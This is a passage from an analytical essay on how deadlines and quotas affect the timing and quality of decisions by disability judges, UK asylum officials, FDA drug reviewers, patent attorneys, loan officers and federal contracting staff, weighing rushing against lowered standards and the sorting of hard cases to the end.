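The auditors sent questionnaires to all 2,415 hearing-office staff in nine states, and 63% replied. Of the 1,277 respondents who handled cases, 209 said they had been told or encouraged to handle them differently that week, and 143 complied. Some managers asked staff to speed up. But one employee recalled a manager saying to hold decisions for signature until Monday so that they would count in the new year, and another said their office closed about 11 cases instead of its usual 145.

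The allegation was partly true. Some local managers did ask people to hold cases back, but senior executives said they had told managers to treat the week as "business as usual." Halfway through the week, the chief judge emailed managers that work should continue normally. The email also confirmed that the week's cases would count in neither year, which probably weakened that instruction.

The executives also blamed training and holidays. About 11% of the judges were at a training event, and staff in the nine states were on leave for 16% of their working hours, up from 13% in the previous pay period. Neither could explain a drop of this size. In a later week with a public holiday, the judges completed about 10,500 more cases than in week 53.

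Several people work on each case, but it counts only when somebody completes the last step. Most of an office could therefore work normally while a judge or clerk at that step held finished cases back, which would explain why 83% of respondents said they had handled cases as usual while the national total collapsed. Judges held 8,571 hearings that week, only 7% fewer than in the same week of 2010. One regional manager had staff keep a separate list of the cases they processed and enter them the following week. Some of the missing decisions may therefore have been finished on time and recorded late, although staff also wrote 43% fewer decisions than in the same week of 2010.

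### What it cost claimants

A claimant whose decision was delayed from Monday 26 September to Monday 3 October waited an extra week, on top of an average wait of 360 days. The total delay depends on whether the judges caught up afterwards.

In August and September 2011, judges completed about 5% more cases than a year earlier. As a rough estimate from the weekly figures, if that trend had continued they would have completed about 7,900 cases in week 53, about 6,000 more than they did. Over the next four weeks they completed about 64,700, close to the 64,800 expected on the same trend. They completed more cases than expected in the first half of October but fewer in the last week, so they made up none of the shortfall over the month.

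Judges may have met October's goals with cases they had held over and then done less new work. A comparison with a single earlier year can't prove this, especially because the agency's October had five weeks in 2010 and four in 2011. If the judges never made up the 6,000 cases, the loss was about two days' output, so everyone further back in the queue would have waited about two working days longer.

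The number of people waiting rose from 771,318 to 787,190 during week 53, but holding cases over caused only part of the increase. New requests were arriving so fast that even a normal slow week would have added nearly 10,000 people.

On the day the committee wrote its letter, the head of the agency decided to count the 53rd week in future. The change was first due to apply in 2016.

### What the judges said about pressure

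Week 53 shows that the count affected when judges completed cases, but it is much less clear whether the count made their decisions worse. GAO surveyed 54 judges in six offices, too few to represent the whole agency, and 47 said the agency put too much emphasis on productivity. One judge told GAO she felt forced to "cut corners." Yet 34 of the 54 thought the emphasis on quality was about right.

Another judge said that a constant push for numbers would lead to more decisions in claimants' favour, because these are quicker. The judges' union made a similar claim in a 2013 lawsuit. According to the trade publication BenefitsPRO, the suit alleged that judges, to clear cases faster, sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have denied. This is one side's allegation in a labour dispute, not a finding.

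If the claim is right, haste leads disability judges to award benefits more often, whereas patent examiners reject more applications on the last day. This difference is plausible, because both groups would be choosing the decision that takes the least work at the time. But neither the survey nor the lawsuit compares decisions made near a deadline with earlier ones. A better test would be to check whether judges award benefits more often in the last week of the month, when they complete about two-fifths of their cases.

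### The promise to clear old asylum claims

In December 2022 the UK prime minister promised to clear the country's "legacy backlog" of asylum claims by the end of 2023. Full Fact's *The UK asylum backlog* explains that these were claims made before 28 June 2022, when new asylum rules took effect. The prime minister also promised to double the number of officials deciding claims and triple their output.

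The backlog started at 98,307 claims and had fallen to 32,109 by 29 October 2023, according to evidence to Parliament reported by EIN, an immigration-law news service. Neal (2024), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, put it at 18,366 on 30 November in *An inspection of asylum casework*. The Independent's *Asylum applications backlog* reported that it was down to 4,537 by 28 December. Officials cleared about 430 old claims a day in November and about 490 a day in December, despite Christmas.

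The government announced that it had cleared the backlog, and the statistics regulator decided to investigate the claim, according to EIN's *Backlog of asylum applications awaiting a decision dips below 100,000*. The Home Office (the interior ministry) later said it had decided all the "workable" cases.

Newer claims did not count toward the promise and had to wait, as uncounted work did in week 53. The Press and Journal reports that the number waiting more than doubled during 2023, from 43,742 to 91,350. Some of this growth was inevitable because people kept applying, but Neal also blamed the focus on older claims.

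### Why so many decisions came at the end

Officials refused more than 15,000 asylum claims in the last quarter of 2023, three times as many as in the previous quarter, according to the think tank IPPR in *Quick decisions on asylum 'could come back to haunt' the Home Office* (2024). A minister told the House of Lords that officials averaged 7.89 initial decisions each in November 2023, up from about 2.6 a year earlier, as Parallel Parliament's *Asylum Claims Debate* (2024) records.

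Some of this surge would have happened without a rush. The Home Office didn't reach its target of 2,500 decision makers until September. Half of them were new, and a recruit could take seven months to become fully effective. Most claimants also needed an interview before a decision, so work begun in the summer led to decisions in the autumn.

The jump in refusals could reflect the order in which the Home Office decided cases rather than a new tendency to refuse. It had started with five nationalities whose claims it accepted at least 95% of the time, using a questionnaire instead of an interview where possible. Neal warned that this could leave the more complex claims until last.

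Officials could also clear a claim without deciding it. The Home Office can treat a claim as withdrawn if, for example, the applicant misses an interview or returns a questionnaire late. Withdrawals rose from 5,255 in 2022 to 24,027 in 2023, and the Home Office, rather than the applicant, initiated 79% of the 2023 withdrawals. Lawyers and charities told Neal's inspectors that some people's claims had been treated as withdrawn because they hadn't returned a questionnaire they had never received.

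Withdrawals made up 22% of all asylum outcomes between June 2022 and November 2023, yet officials formally checked the quality of only one withdrawal between January and October 2023. IPPR counted just over 8,000 withdrawals in the last three months of the year, about a third of the annual total. That is more than the quarter an even pace would have produced, but most withdrawals still came earlier in the year.

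### How much of the fall in quality was due to the date?

The Home Office has specialists score a sample of its decisions. A decision rated satisfactory may contain minor errors but no serious ones. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, a later chief inspector, Tuckett (2026), used these scores to track the quality of decisions after the deadline.

| Period | Satisfactory decisions |
|---|---|
| July 2019 – December 2020 | About 75% |
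| April 2023 – March 2024 | 45% |
| April 2024 – March 2025 | 51% |
| November 2024 – October 2025 | 54% |

The specialists thought most of the unsatisfactory decisions still reached the right outcome. They rated only 6–7% of decisions as probably wrong in each of the last three periods, with no peak in the year of the deadline.

The scores are uncertain. The Home Office changed its scoring method in October 2022, as *A quick one from me on the stats* points out, so comparing its 52% score for 2023–24 with 2019–2020 is doubtful. The deadline also weakened the checks. Managers paused routine sampling so that specialists could help new recruits, and in September 2023 a manager told inspectors that the checks covered 1.67% of decisions instead of the required 3.5%. In February 2026 a minister said that the Home Office had delayed publishing its 2024–25 scores while it reviewed the method, according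 to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

At face value, quality fell by about 30 points and then recovered by 6 to 9. If the recovery came entirely from the deadline passing, the deadline would account for 20–30% of the fall. The true share could be smaller, because the Home Office started a quality improvement plan in March 2025 and some recruits had gained experience by then.

The deadline's effect on quality could also be larger than the yearly figures suggest. The Home Office set new backlog targets after 2023, so later officials were under pressure too. A yearly average can also hide a few much worse months. Suppose the specialists sampled the same number of decisions each month, and 51% were satisfactory in every month of 2023–24 except the last three of 2023. The rate in those three months would have to be 27% to bring the year's average down to 45%. Monthly scores would show whether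 this happened.

The appeal figures are also inconclusive. New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 in 2023–24, but officials were also refusing far more claims. Tuckett found that 74% of the refusals that a Home Office review unit withdrew in 2024, before an appeal hearing, were wrong or partly flawed. The unit had already decided not to defend these refusals, so the figure is weak evidence about refusals in general. After a change of computer system, the Home Office could not tell its decision-making units how appeals against their decisions had turned out.

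The evidence for the effect of new staff and shorter procedures is stronger. The Home Office hired more than 800 decision makers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job required. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, concluded in December 2025 that lower recruitment standards had harmed the quality of decisions. Managers also let recruits work without full checks after writing three good decisions instead of five.

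In March 2023 the Home Office told staff to finish straightforward asylum interviews within two hours, and units soon applied the limit to almost all interviews. Neal's inspectors sampled 11 interviews from after the change, and none had finished within two hours. The limit stayed in place after the deadline, though the Home Office later allowed extensions. Between October 2024 and June 2025, almost 18% of completed interviews required a second interview, compared with 2.1% at the time of an inspection in 2021, before the limit.

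Ministers and managers introduced most of these measures to meet the deadline, so the deadline was partly a cause of the harm the measures did. But officials were already working under them months before December 2023, and some of the measures continued long afterwards. Most of the measured fall in quality therefore seems to have come from how the Home Office prepared for the deadline, not from a last-minute rush.

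## Do reviewers rush when there is no quota?

Drug regulators approve unusually many medicines in December, although researchers know of no regulator with a calendar-year quota. In the US, staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read applications that can run to 100,000 pages, then decide whether a company may sell a new drug, at what dose, for which patients and with what warnings.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected 3,312 US drug approvals from January 1980 to September 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to June 2014. They think reviewers treat the start of a new year or a holiday as an informal deadline because people like to begin it without unfinished work.

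### Approvals by the calendar

An even pace would put 8.3% of approvals in December. The actual share was 15.07% in the US and 21.06% in the other countries, an excess mass of about 0.8 and 1.5 respectively. Within each month, the days from the 21st onwards had more approvals than the earlier ten-day stretches, by 45.5% in the US and 50.5% in the other countries. About four percentage points of each gap arise because this last stretch is usually longer than ten days.

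Holidays provide a cleaner test because they differ between countries. US approvals rose by very roughly half in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals elsewhere fell slightly. In the week before Lunar New Year, approvals rose in China, Japan and South Korea and fell in the US and Europe. The Asian increase is statistically weak, but the overall pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the reviewers' local holidays.

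The international dates are less reliable than the American ones. They come from a commercial database and mark the first day a drug was either registered or launched in a country, so some may reflect a company's sales plans.

### Is there a hidden quota?

FDA reviewers rush in December, but if they felt they had an unwritten quota to fill for the budget, they should rush in September, when the agency's fiscal year ends. The FDA reports its approvals to Congress by fiscal year when it asks for money.

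This argument is good but not conclusive, because the FDA also publishes a count of its "novel" drugs (those never before sold in the US) for each calendar year. Its report on the 46 novel drugs of 2025, *Advancing Health Through Innovation*, is the fifteenth annual report of its kind. In December 2018 the head of the agency publicised a record number of approvals. So 31 December is now something like a reporting date for novel drugs. But the annual reports can't explain a surge that was already there in the 1980s.

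The formal time limits don't explain the December surge either. The FDA aims to decide standard applications within 300 days and urgent ones within 180, and the European and Japanese agencies have similar targets. These deadlines would produce a surge only if unusually many applications came due in December, and Cohen and colleagues found that this wasn't the case.

### How large is the surge now?

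The surge has probably shrunk a great deal in the US. An FDA spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that from the 1980s until 1992, when Congress introduced formal review deadlines, almost 40% of approvals came in December. The spokesperson said approvals have been more evenly spread since then. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* (2020), the spokesperson put December's current share at about 12% of approvals of new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient the agency has not approved before).

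The 40% figure probably also describes only these new drugs. If both figures applied to all the approvals in the study, the average would be 15% only if about 11% of the approvals came from the years before 1993, which make up a third of the period. Still, the reply is a fair criticism of the 15%, which pools 37 years and may describe neither the old system nor the present one.

December's 12% share of approvals is an excess mass of about 0.4, and some of that may be ordinary planning. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) describes the reviewers as preparing for time out of the office. If applications came due evenly through the year, and reviewers who would be away finished everything due in the first week of January before they left, December would have 38 days' worth of approvals, or 10.4% of the year's total. That would explain about half of the gap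 between an even pace and 12% without anyone rushing a decision to clear their desk.

Recent figures are consistent with a small year-end surge or none. The FDA approved 226 drugs in 2025, including 27 in December, the busiest month (Lanier, 2026, *US FDA caps 2025 with December high of 27 drug approvals*). But if 226 approvals fell at random across twelve months, the busiest month would typically have about 26. Ten years of data are more informative. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Novel Approvals Peak Near Year-End, Analysis Of Last Decade Suggests* found that novel approvals from 2014 to 2023 were concentrated in August, November and December, with January and June the slowest months. The slow January is consistent with reviewers finishing work early, but a year-end rush wouldn't explain the busy August.

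### Are December drugs less safe?

A hurried reviewer might approve a drug she should have turned down, approve a good drug at too high a dose, or leave a dangerous interaction off the label.

To look for such mistakes, Cohen and colleagues counted reports of adverse effects, which doctors, patients and companies send to regulators when someone falls ill after taking a drug. They compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, using a regression that can be written as

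log(1 + reports) = a + b × (approved in December) + disease-and-year effects + error

The US estimate of b is 0.207. Since e^0.207 is about 1.23, this means roughly 23% more reports for December drugs. The table gives the same conversion for the other dates.

| Approved in | US reports | EU reports |
|---|---|---|
| December | +23% | +18% |
| Last days of a month | +24% | +8% |
| Week before Thanksgiving | +144% | −27% |

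Cohen and colleagues summarise the December effect as about 20%. The US figure just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, with a plausible range from zero to about 50%. Even that range may be too narrow. Each drug appears in the US data once for every disease it treats, nearly three times on average, with the same reports each time. The error calculation allows for similarities between drugs for the same disease but apparently not for these repeats.

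Popular drugs get more reports because more people take them. When Cohen and colleagues adjusted the US figures for the number of prescriptions and for whether the drug had an urgent review, the December gap grew to about 41%. They also checked whether December drugs were harder to judge, and found they were no more likely than others to have an unusual molecular structure or to be the first of their class. These are sensible checks, but a drug can be hard to judge for many other reasons, such as a messy clinical trial.

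Companies might also exploit the rush by timing their riskier applications to come due in December. The review period is ten months for standard applications and six for urgent ones, so they would submit these in February and June respectively. Cohen and colleagues used the application dates of 1,890 drugs approved after 1998 to work out when each was due. The drugs due in December had about 12% fewer reports than others, which is some evidence against the idea. But the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question, since the data fit anything from 41% fewer to 31% more.

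The most direct evidence of haste comes from comparing years. When December's share of a year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, drugs approved that month had about 10% more reports each. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers either had more work left or felt more pressure to raise a low total, but they couldn't tell which because they had no dates for rejections.

Some of the other results are harder to believe. Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving had more than twice as many reports as others, which seems far too large a difference to come from one hurried week, and the estimate is based on fewer than about a hundred approvals. Lunar New Year was included as a check because it should not affect reviewers in the US. Yet drugs that the FDA approved in the week before it had about 67% more reports of deaths, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that something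 other than haste can produce such differences.

In *Everyone's a Critic*, a commentary on an earlier draft, Koblitz (2020) objects that several layers of staff must sign off on each drug and may have settled the safety questions long before December. This makes it less likely that a plainly dangerous drug is approved in a Christmas rush. The objection is a weaker answer to worries about the label, which the agency usually finishes at the end of a review.

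### The estimate of 1,400 deaths

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed review costs at least 1,400 lives a year in the US and EU. The arithmetic is short:

- 77 December drugs × 1,200 reports each × 20% = about 18,500 extra reports
- 18,500 × 7.6% (the share of US reports that involve a death) = about 1,400 deaths

They assume that regulators would have approved the same drugs anyway, but with better labels and doses. Under other assumptions, the total is as high as 9,000.

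The figure of 77 drugs is puzzling because the study's own totals imply about 14 December approvals a year in the US and 30 in the whole international sample, including Asia, for a total of 44. The 77 may come from a different way of counting, but using 44 would lower the estimate to about 800 deaths.

The 20% figure is even less certain. It comes from a calculation with logarithms, which describes proportional differences between typical drugs. The 1,200 figure, however, is an average that a few drugs with huge numbers of reports can dominate. In an analysis better suited to averages, December drugs had about twice as many reports in the US and no clear excess in the EU. The estimated deaths could therefore be several times higher or close to zero.

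A report of a death also doesn't show that the drug caused it, but doctors and patients fail to report many real cases. The figure of 1,400 is best read as an illustration of how much harm a modest drop in quality could do when millions of people take a drug.

Cohen and colleagues also stress that they could not measure how many patients the December drugs helped. If regulators are normally too cautious, laxer reviews in December might even do more good than harm. But that would be a reason to loosen reviews all year, and the researchers instead propose capping year-end approvals or reviewing them again.

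### A clock for every application

The FDA's drug reviews also provide good evidence on rushes before per-case deadlines. Until 1992 the agency had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let it charge companies for reviews, and in return it promised to decide 90% of applications within six months for urgent ("priority") drugs and twelve months for standard ones. The standard limit was cut to ten months in 1997. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the FDA's spending on new drug reviews.

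Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved that month. After 1992, a priority drug's chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped almost twelvefold. Before 1992, the chance of approval in the sixth month had been low.

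Approvals of standard drugs peaked in the twelfth month under the first deadline and in the tenth under the second. Since the peak moved when the law changed the deadline, there is little doubt that the deadline caused the timing.

### The dispute over safety

It is much less certain that these last-minute approvals are less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that they were, but the agency said it could not reproduce the numbers. The dispute was about withdrawals for safety reasons and new boxed warnings, the most prominent warnings on a US drug label.

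Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures, shown below beside the counts the FDA released. Both sides compared 88 drugs approved near the deadline with 226 others. The last row combines the FDA's two lists and counts each entry once.

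| Count | Near the deadline | Other approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter: withdrawal or boxed warning | 15% | 5% |
| FDA: withdrawal | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| FDA: new boxed warning | 11.4% | 8.4% |
| FDA: either | 14.8% | 10.2% |

Carpenter and the agency agree almost exactly on the drugs approved near the deadline. Among the other drugs, the agency found twice as many problems as Carpenter did.

Neither of the agency's own gaps is statistically significant, but the counts are too small to show that the deadline is harmless. Five of the withdrawn drugs were approved near the deadline and six at other times. At the same percentages, the gap in withdrawals would be significant only with about three times as many drugs. Warnings are also few, and two of the ten for drugs approved near the deadline were for two forms of the same antibiotic, Trovan.

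Later studies have not settled the matter. Carpenter and colleagues' 2012 analysis of 337 drugs found that approval in the last two months before the deadline raised the odds of a new boxed warning by a factor of 3.3 and of a safety withdrawal by a factor of 6.9, though the withdrawal figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 32.

Schick, Miller and other FDA officials then published their own analysis, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017). It covered 219 drugs, of which 11 were later withdrawn and 30 received new boxed warnings. Approval close to the deadline did not predict either problem, Mezher reports in *FDA Officials* (2017). The officials concluded that reviewers might not be able to foresee such problems from the data they have, in which case more time wouldn't help.

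An independent study from the same year, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), found the opposite. It followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found 1.9 times as many safety problems among those approved near the deadline, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.1. The study included biologics, such as antibodies, and counted more kinds of problem than the officials did. Nearly half of its 123 events were safety communications, which are official notices about a new risk. More events make it easier to detect a difference, though a notice is usually less serious than a withdrawal.

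Downing and colleagues also found fewer than half as many problems among drugs whose reviews took less than 200 days as among those with longer reviews. So a fast review is not a bad sign in itself, perhaps because reviewers finish the easiest applications early and are left with the doubtful ones at the deadline.

Drugs approved near the deadline probably do have more safety problems later, since most of the independent estimates and even the agency's raw percentages show this pattern. The size of the difference is uncertain, as is how much of it is due to haste. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, some staff complained that the deadlines left too little time to consult outside advisers and led to a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved near the deadline were less likely to have gone before an advisory committee, but only one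 of their two models showed a clear difference.

The deadlines matter at least as much now. The FDA met its review goals 96% of the time in 2025, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.

### Approve or reject?

Hurried patent examiners reject applications, as the shotgun rejections showed, but hurried drug regulators seem to approve them. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to how visible the consequences of each decision are. An approval immediately counts as output that the agency can cite when it asks Congress for money, while harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. A rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, and nobody can count the people it saved. Cohen told Pharmaceutical Technology that regulators have no way to run that "counterfactual check."

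For a patent examiner, the costs fall the other way, since a rejection is easier to revisit than a mistaken allowance.

This account is plausible, but the drug evidence does not really show that haste makes regulators more lenient, because Cohen and colleagues' data contain only approved drugs. Suppose an agency normally decides ten applications a month and approves six. In December it decides twenty and approves ten. Approvals have risen by two-thirds, but the approval rate has fallen from 60% to 50%. Rejections have risen even more, from four to ten, but the published approval dates would not show this.

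Drug reviewers may have some reason to reject applications before a per-case deadline. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection then often just passes the work back to the company, with much less risk to the agency's reputation. A drug reviewer short of time could therefore behave like a patent examiner.

Which decision is easiest for a hurried reviewer depends on the rules of the office.

| Reviewer | Likely easy way out | Why it is easy | Evidence that haste favours it |
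|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Reject | Earns the same credit and can be revisited | Good |
| Drug regulator | Approve | Wins credit now, while harm appears later | Weak, because the dates of rejections are missing |
| Disability judge | Award benefits | Said to take less time | Judges' own accounts |
| UK asylum official | Treat the claim as withdrawn | Clears the claim without judging it | Mixed, since most withdrawals came before the final quarter |
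| Federal civil judge | None | Granting or denying a motion both take it off the list | Shares granted and denied barely change |

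## Are late decisions worse because they are rushed, or because hard cases are left to last?

A patent examiner may hold doubtful applications until the deadline, and a drug reviewer may finish the easy applications early. Either habit makes late decisions look worse even if nobody rushes.

Suppose a reviewer decides 100 cases in a quota period. Eighty are easy and 20 are hard. She gets 5% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones wrong, no matter when she decides them. She leaves all the hard cases and 20 of the easy ones to the last day.

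| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier days | 60 | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| Last day | 20 | 20 | 6 | 15% |
| Whole period | 80 | 20 | 9 | 9% |

The reviewer's error rate triples on the last day, but the deadline caused none of her nine mistakes, because she would have made nine whatever order she reviewed the cases in.

A second reviewer takes the same cases in random order and also leaves 40 to the last day. She would normally get 9% of those wrong, but because she is short of time, she gets 15% wrong. Her last day looks like the first reviewer's, yet she makes 11.4 mistakes over the period instead of nine.

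The order in which reviewers take cases can also hide the effect of rushing. Suppose a third reviewer leaves 40 easy cases to the last day, and rushing doubles her error rate on them from 5% to 10%. She gets about 12% of her earlier cases wrong because they include all the hard ones, so her last day still looks more accurate than the rest of the period.

Reviewers who approve or refuse applications can also lower their standard. A loan officer who needs one more loan this month may judge an applicant's risk correctly and approve him anyway. Hurry should lead reviewers to refuse some good applicants and approve some bad ones. A lower standard leads them to approve more bad applicants but refuse fewer good ones, so it does harm only if the usual standard was about right or already too loose.

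### Evidence that can separate them

The cleanest evidence comes from cases whose timing depends on chance or on a rule unrelated to difficulty. Petkun's comparison of motions filed just before and just after a cut-off uses such cases, and so does the test that grouped drugs by the month they were due instead of the month they were approved. Hard cases should be equally common in the groups being compared, so leaving them to last can't explain a difference between the groups, though hurry or a lower standard still could.

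A change in the deadline can also help tell the two explanations apart if the mix of cases stays the same, but only if researchers count total mistakes. Suppose an office abolishes its deadline and both reviewers start working at an even pace, in random order. The last-day rise in mistakes disappears for both. The first reviewer still makes nine mistakes in total, while the second goes from 11.4 to nine. After the US patent office changed its bonuses in 2011, the deadline spike in easily reversed rejections fell to almost zero, according to NBER's *Deadline Effects on Productivity*. That drop alone could mean either that examiners stopped hurrying or that they stopped saving doubtful applications for the last day.

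Otherwise, researchers can try to measure difficulty and compare cases of similar difficulty. The first reviewer gets 5% of her easy cases wrong both on the last day and before it, which shows that she isn't hurrying them. But this method only works if difficulty is measured well. If the office's records flag only half of the hard cases, the other ten are counted as easy, and the error rate among cases counted as easy rises from 5% to about 12% on the last day. Two-thirds of the original gap then remains after the adjustment and looks like the effect of haste.

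Researchers can check how the quality gap between late and earlier decisions changes as they account for more features of the cases. If the gap shrinks a lot, unrecorded features may well explain the rest. If it hardly changes, it is less likely that the gap comes from hard cases being left to last, provided the recorded features are related to difficulty.

### Patent attorneys at the end of the month

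The attorneys who prepare and file patent applications for inventors and companies also have deadlines. Balasubramanian, Lee and Sivadasan (2018) studied them in *Deadlines, Workflows, Task Sorting, and Work Quality*. One of the researchers had noticed a spike in applications on 29 February and wondered whether every month ended that way, according to Drexel LeBow's *How Deadlines Affect Overall Work Quality*. They combined filing records from thousands of firms over several decades with interviews, surveys of inventors and working documents from law firms.

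Applications filed in the month-end spikes were more complex than others, and their quality was lower.

Complex work can pile up at a deadline without anybody choosing to leave it until last. Suppose an attorney wants to finish every application in the month she starts it, and the month has 20 working days. She has to rush an application that needs two days' work only if she starts it on the last day, but she has to rush one that needs twelve days if she starts it on any of the last 11 days. So hard applications are more likely to be finished at the deadline and more likely to get less time than they need.

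Sorting is clearly part of the explanation, since month-end applications differ from the rest. Hurry also seems to matter, because Balasubramanian and colleagues found a bigger drop in measures of the work process than in measures of its outcome. A difficult invention should worsen both, whereas a rushed draft mostly contains slips that the attorney can fix later. This evidence is only suggestive, because it depends on how well each measure captures quality and the month-end applications were not chosen at random.

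Their model also implies that the deadlines speed up work only slightly. A law firm may benefit more through its working capital, presumably because it can bill for finished applications sooner. A firm could therefore have a good financial reason to keep a monthly deadline that does little for its clients.

Companies can also create a rush by choosing when to file. Rayeni and Khan (2026), in *Do Managers Time Patent Filings?*, found that firms file almost 40% of the year's patents in the last quarter, an excess mass of about 0.6, and that these patents are of lower quality. The pattern was strongest in firms whose financial year ends in December, and it weakened after a change in the law gave firms more reason not to time filings this way. They conclude that managers are trying to make the year's figures look better. A manager doing this might lower her standards and file inventions she would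 normally drop, or hurry and file good inventions before they are ready. If firms were simply leaving hard cases to last, the pattern wouldn't depend on their accounting year.

### Loan officers and their monthly targets

Mortgage officers help applicants through the process, and many lenders require them to produce a minimum number of loans a month. In *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers' decisions*, Tzioumis and Gee (2013) used daily records from one US commercial bank with such a quota. Officers greatly increased their output towards the end of the month, partly by processing applications faster and partly by approving some marginal ones. Borrowers whose loans dated from the last working day of the month were more likely to fall behind on their payments.

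The order in which officers handled applications does not explain this well. If they had left the hard applications to last, processing times should have been longer at month-end, but they were shorter. If they had left the easy ones to last, fewer of those borrowers should have fallen behind on their payments.

Hurry and a lower standard are harder to separate, because a few marginal approvals can raise the average risk a lot. Suppose an officer normally makes 20 loans, each with a 2% chance of trouble, and adds five with a 10% chance. The average rises to 3.6%, although the first 20 loans are as good as ever. Careless checking of all 25 could produce the same average. Looking only at loans to clearly strong applicants would distinguish the two explanations, because only careless checking should make those loans worse.

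Other research on lending points more towards a lower standard. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines a bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. These officers received applications similar to those of colleagues who stayed on salary, so the study comes close to changing the incentive while keeping the cases the same. The new pay led to 31% more loans, 15% larger loans and a 28% higher default rate. Reordering the cases could not have raised the overall default rate. Agarwal and Ben-David blame lax approval and aggressive loan terms, and also found that poor loans were more likely at month-end. The month-end finding is weaker than the overall one because loans were not randomly assigned to dates.

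Car dealers seem to behave similarly. Jansen, Pierce and colleagues (2022), in *Product Sales Incentive Spillovers to the Lending Market*, studied loans to risky borrowers at more than 3,500 US dealerships. They found high default rates on new-car loans made at the end of the month, when dealers are trying to reach sales targets that earn them a manufacturer's bonus.

A month-end push need not lower lending standards if officers also lose money on bad loans. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) examined a large international bank whose bonuses rewarded loan volume but penalised poor performance. Officers at risk of losing their bonus put more effort into finding new customers and monitoring existing borrowers, and both increases were larger towards the end of the month.

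### When a looser standard may be a better one

Some month-end approvals may even correct earlier mistakes. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, used confidential federal records of US mortgage applications. They report that applications arrive evenly but roughly half of all loans close in the last week of the month. That share looks too high, because they also report that daily closings are flat in the first week, about 15% higher a week before month-end and 80% higher on the last day. Those figures would put only about 30% of closings in the last seven days.

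In the first week of the month, lenders were 2.4 percentage points less likely to approve Black applicants than White applicants with similar finances and the same recommendation from the lender's software. By the last week the gap was about zero.

Arithmetic could explain part of such a change. The data record the date a loan closes, not the date the lender approved it, and borrowers have their own reasons to close at month-end, such as paying less interest in advance. Giacoletti and colleagues give an example in which a lender approves 100 of 160 Black applicants and 700 of 840 White applicants, a gap of 20.8 points. If 30% more loans close in each group at month-end and refusals stay the same, the gap falls to 18.2 points although the lender treats nobody differently. But they also found that Black borrowers' share of the loans was 5–7% higher in the last week than in the first, which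 an equal percentage increase in both groups' loans can't explain. They estimate that borrowers' own reasons account for less than half of the narrowing, and probably about a quarter.

Pressure on loan officers probably explains much of the rest. One sample contract requires at least three loans or $600,000 of lending a month. The gap narrowed by 25–35% more among officers who had been in the bottom half of their firm the month before, even when the researchers compared the same officer at different times.

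A lower standard is only one possible reason. In a national survey, Black borrowers were more likely to have needed paperwork refiled, a property valuation revised or a credit error corrected. A loan officer who is short of her target as the deadline approaches has more reason to do that work, so she may put extra effort into applications she would otherwise let fail.

In most of the tests, loans to Black borrowers performed better relative to loans to White borrowers at month-end than earlier in the month. If lenders were simply approving worse risks at month-end, more of those borrowers should have defaulted. The results suggest instead that lenders were too strict with Black applicants earlier in the month. However, the repayment evidence comes mostly from before 2018, while the 2.4-point gap comes from 2018–2022.

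These findings are consistent with the higher delinquency that Tzioumis and Gee found, because month-end loans could be worse on average even if the extra loans to one group are sound.

### Federal contracts in the last week of September

US government agencies generally lose any money they have not committed by 30 September, when the fiscal year ends. They hold some back in case of an emergency and then have to spend whatever is left. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009. The last week of the year accounted for 8.7% of spending, more than four times the 1.9% expected at an even pace.

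All three explanations are plausible here. Contracting staff have less time for each purchase. Agencies may save low-priority projects for the end and fund them only if money remains. And when unspent money is about to expire, almost any purchase seems better than none.

Liebman and Mahoney found that Pacific-time spending on contracts under $100,000 jumped 75% on the last day of the fiscal year, with no such effect for larger contracts or earlier in the week. A former procurement officer on the West Coast said that he got a call at 9 p.m. every 30 September, just after the year had ended in the east, asking whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left.

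To measure quality, they used the government's ratings of 686 large technology projects with total planned spending of $130 billion. Each project's score, from 0 to 10, was the average of its ratings for cost, schedule and the agency's chief information officer's assessment, or the officer's assessment alone if that was lower. According to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), the published version of the study found that 25.79% of projects from the last week were in the two lowest of five groups, compared with 3.04% of the others. The odds of a lower score were at least 2.3 times as high for last-week projects.

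Those percentages are probably shares of spending, because the matching chart in the working paper gave expensive projects more weight. When Liebman and Mahoney counted every project equally there, the figures were 10.6% and 5.7%. About 96 projects began in the last week, so 10.6% is only about ten of them. The drop in quality seems real, but a few very large failures account for much of its size.

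Liebman and Mahoney tested several alternatives to their own account:

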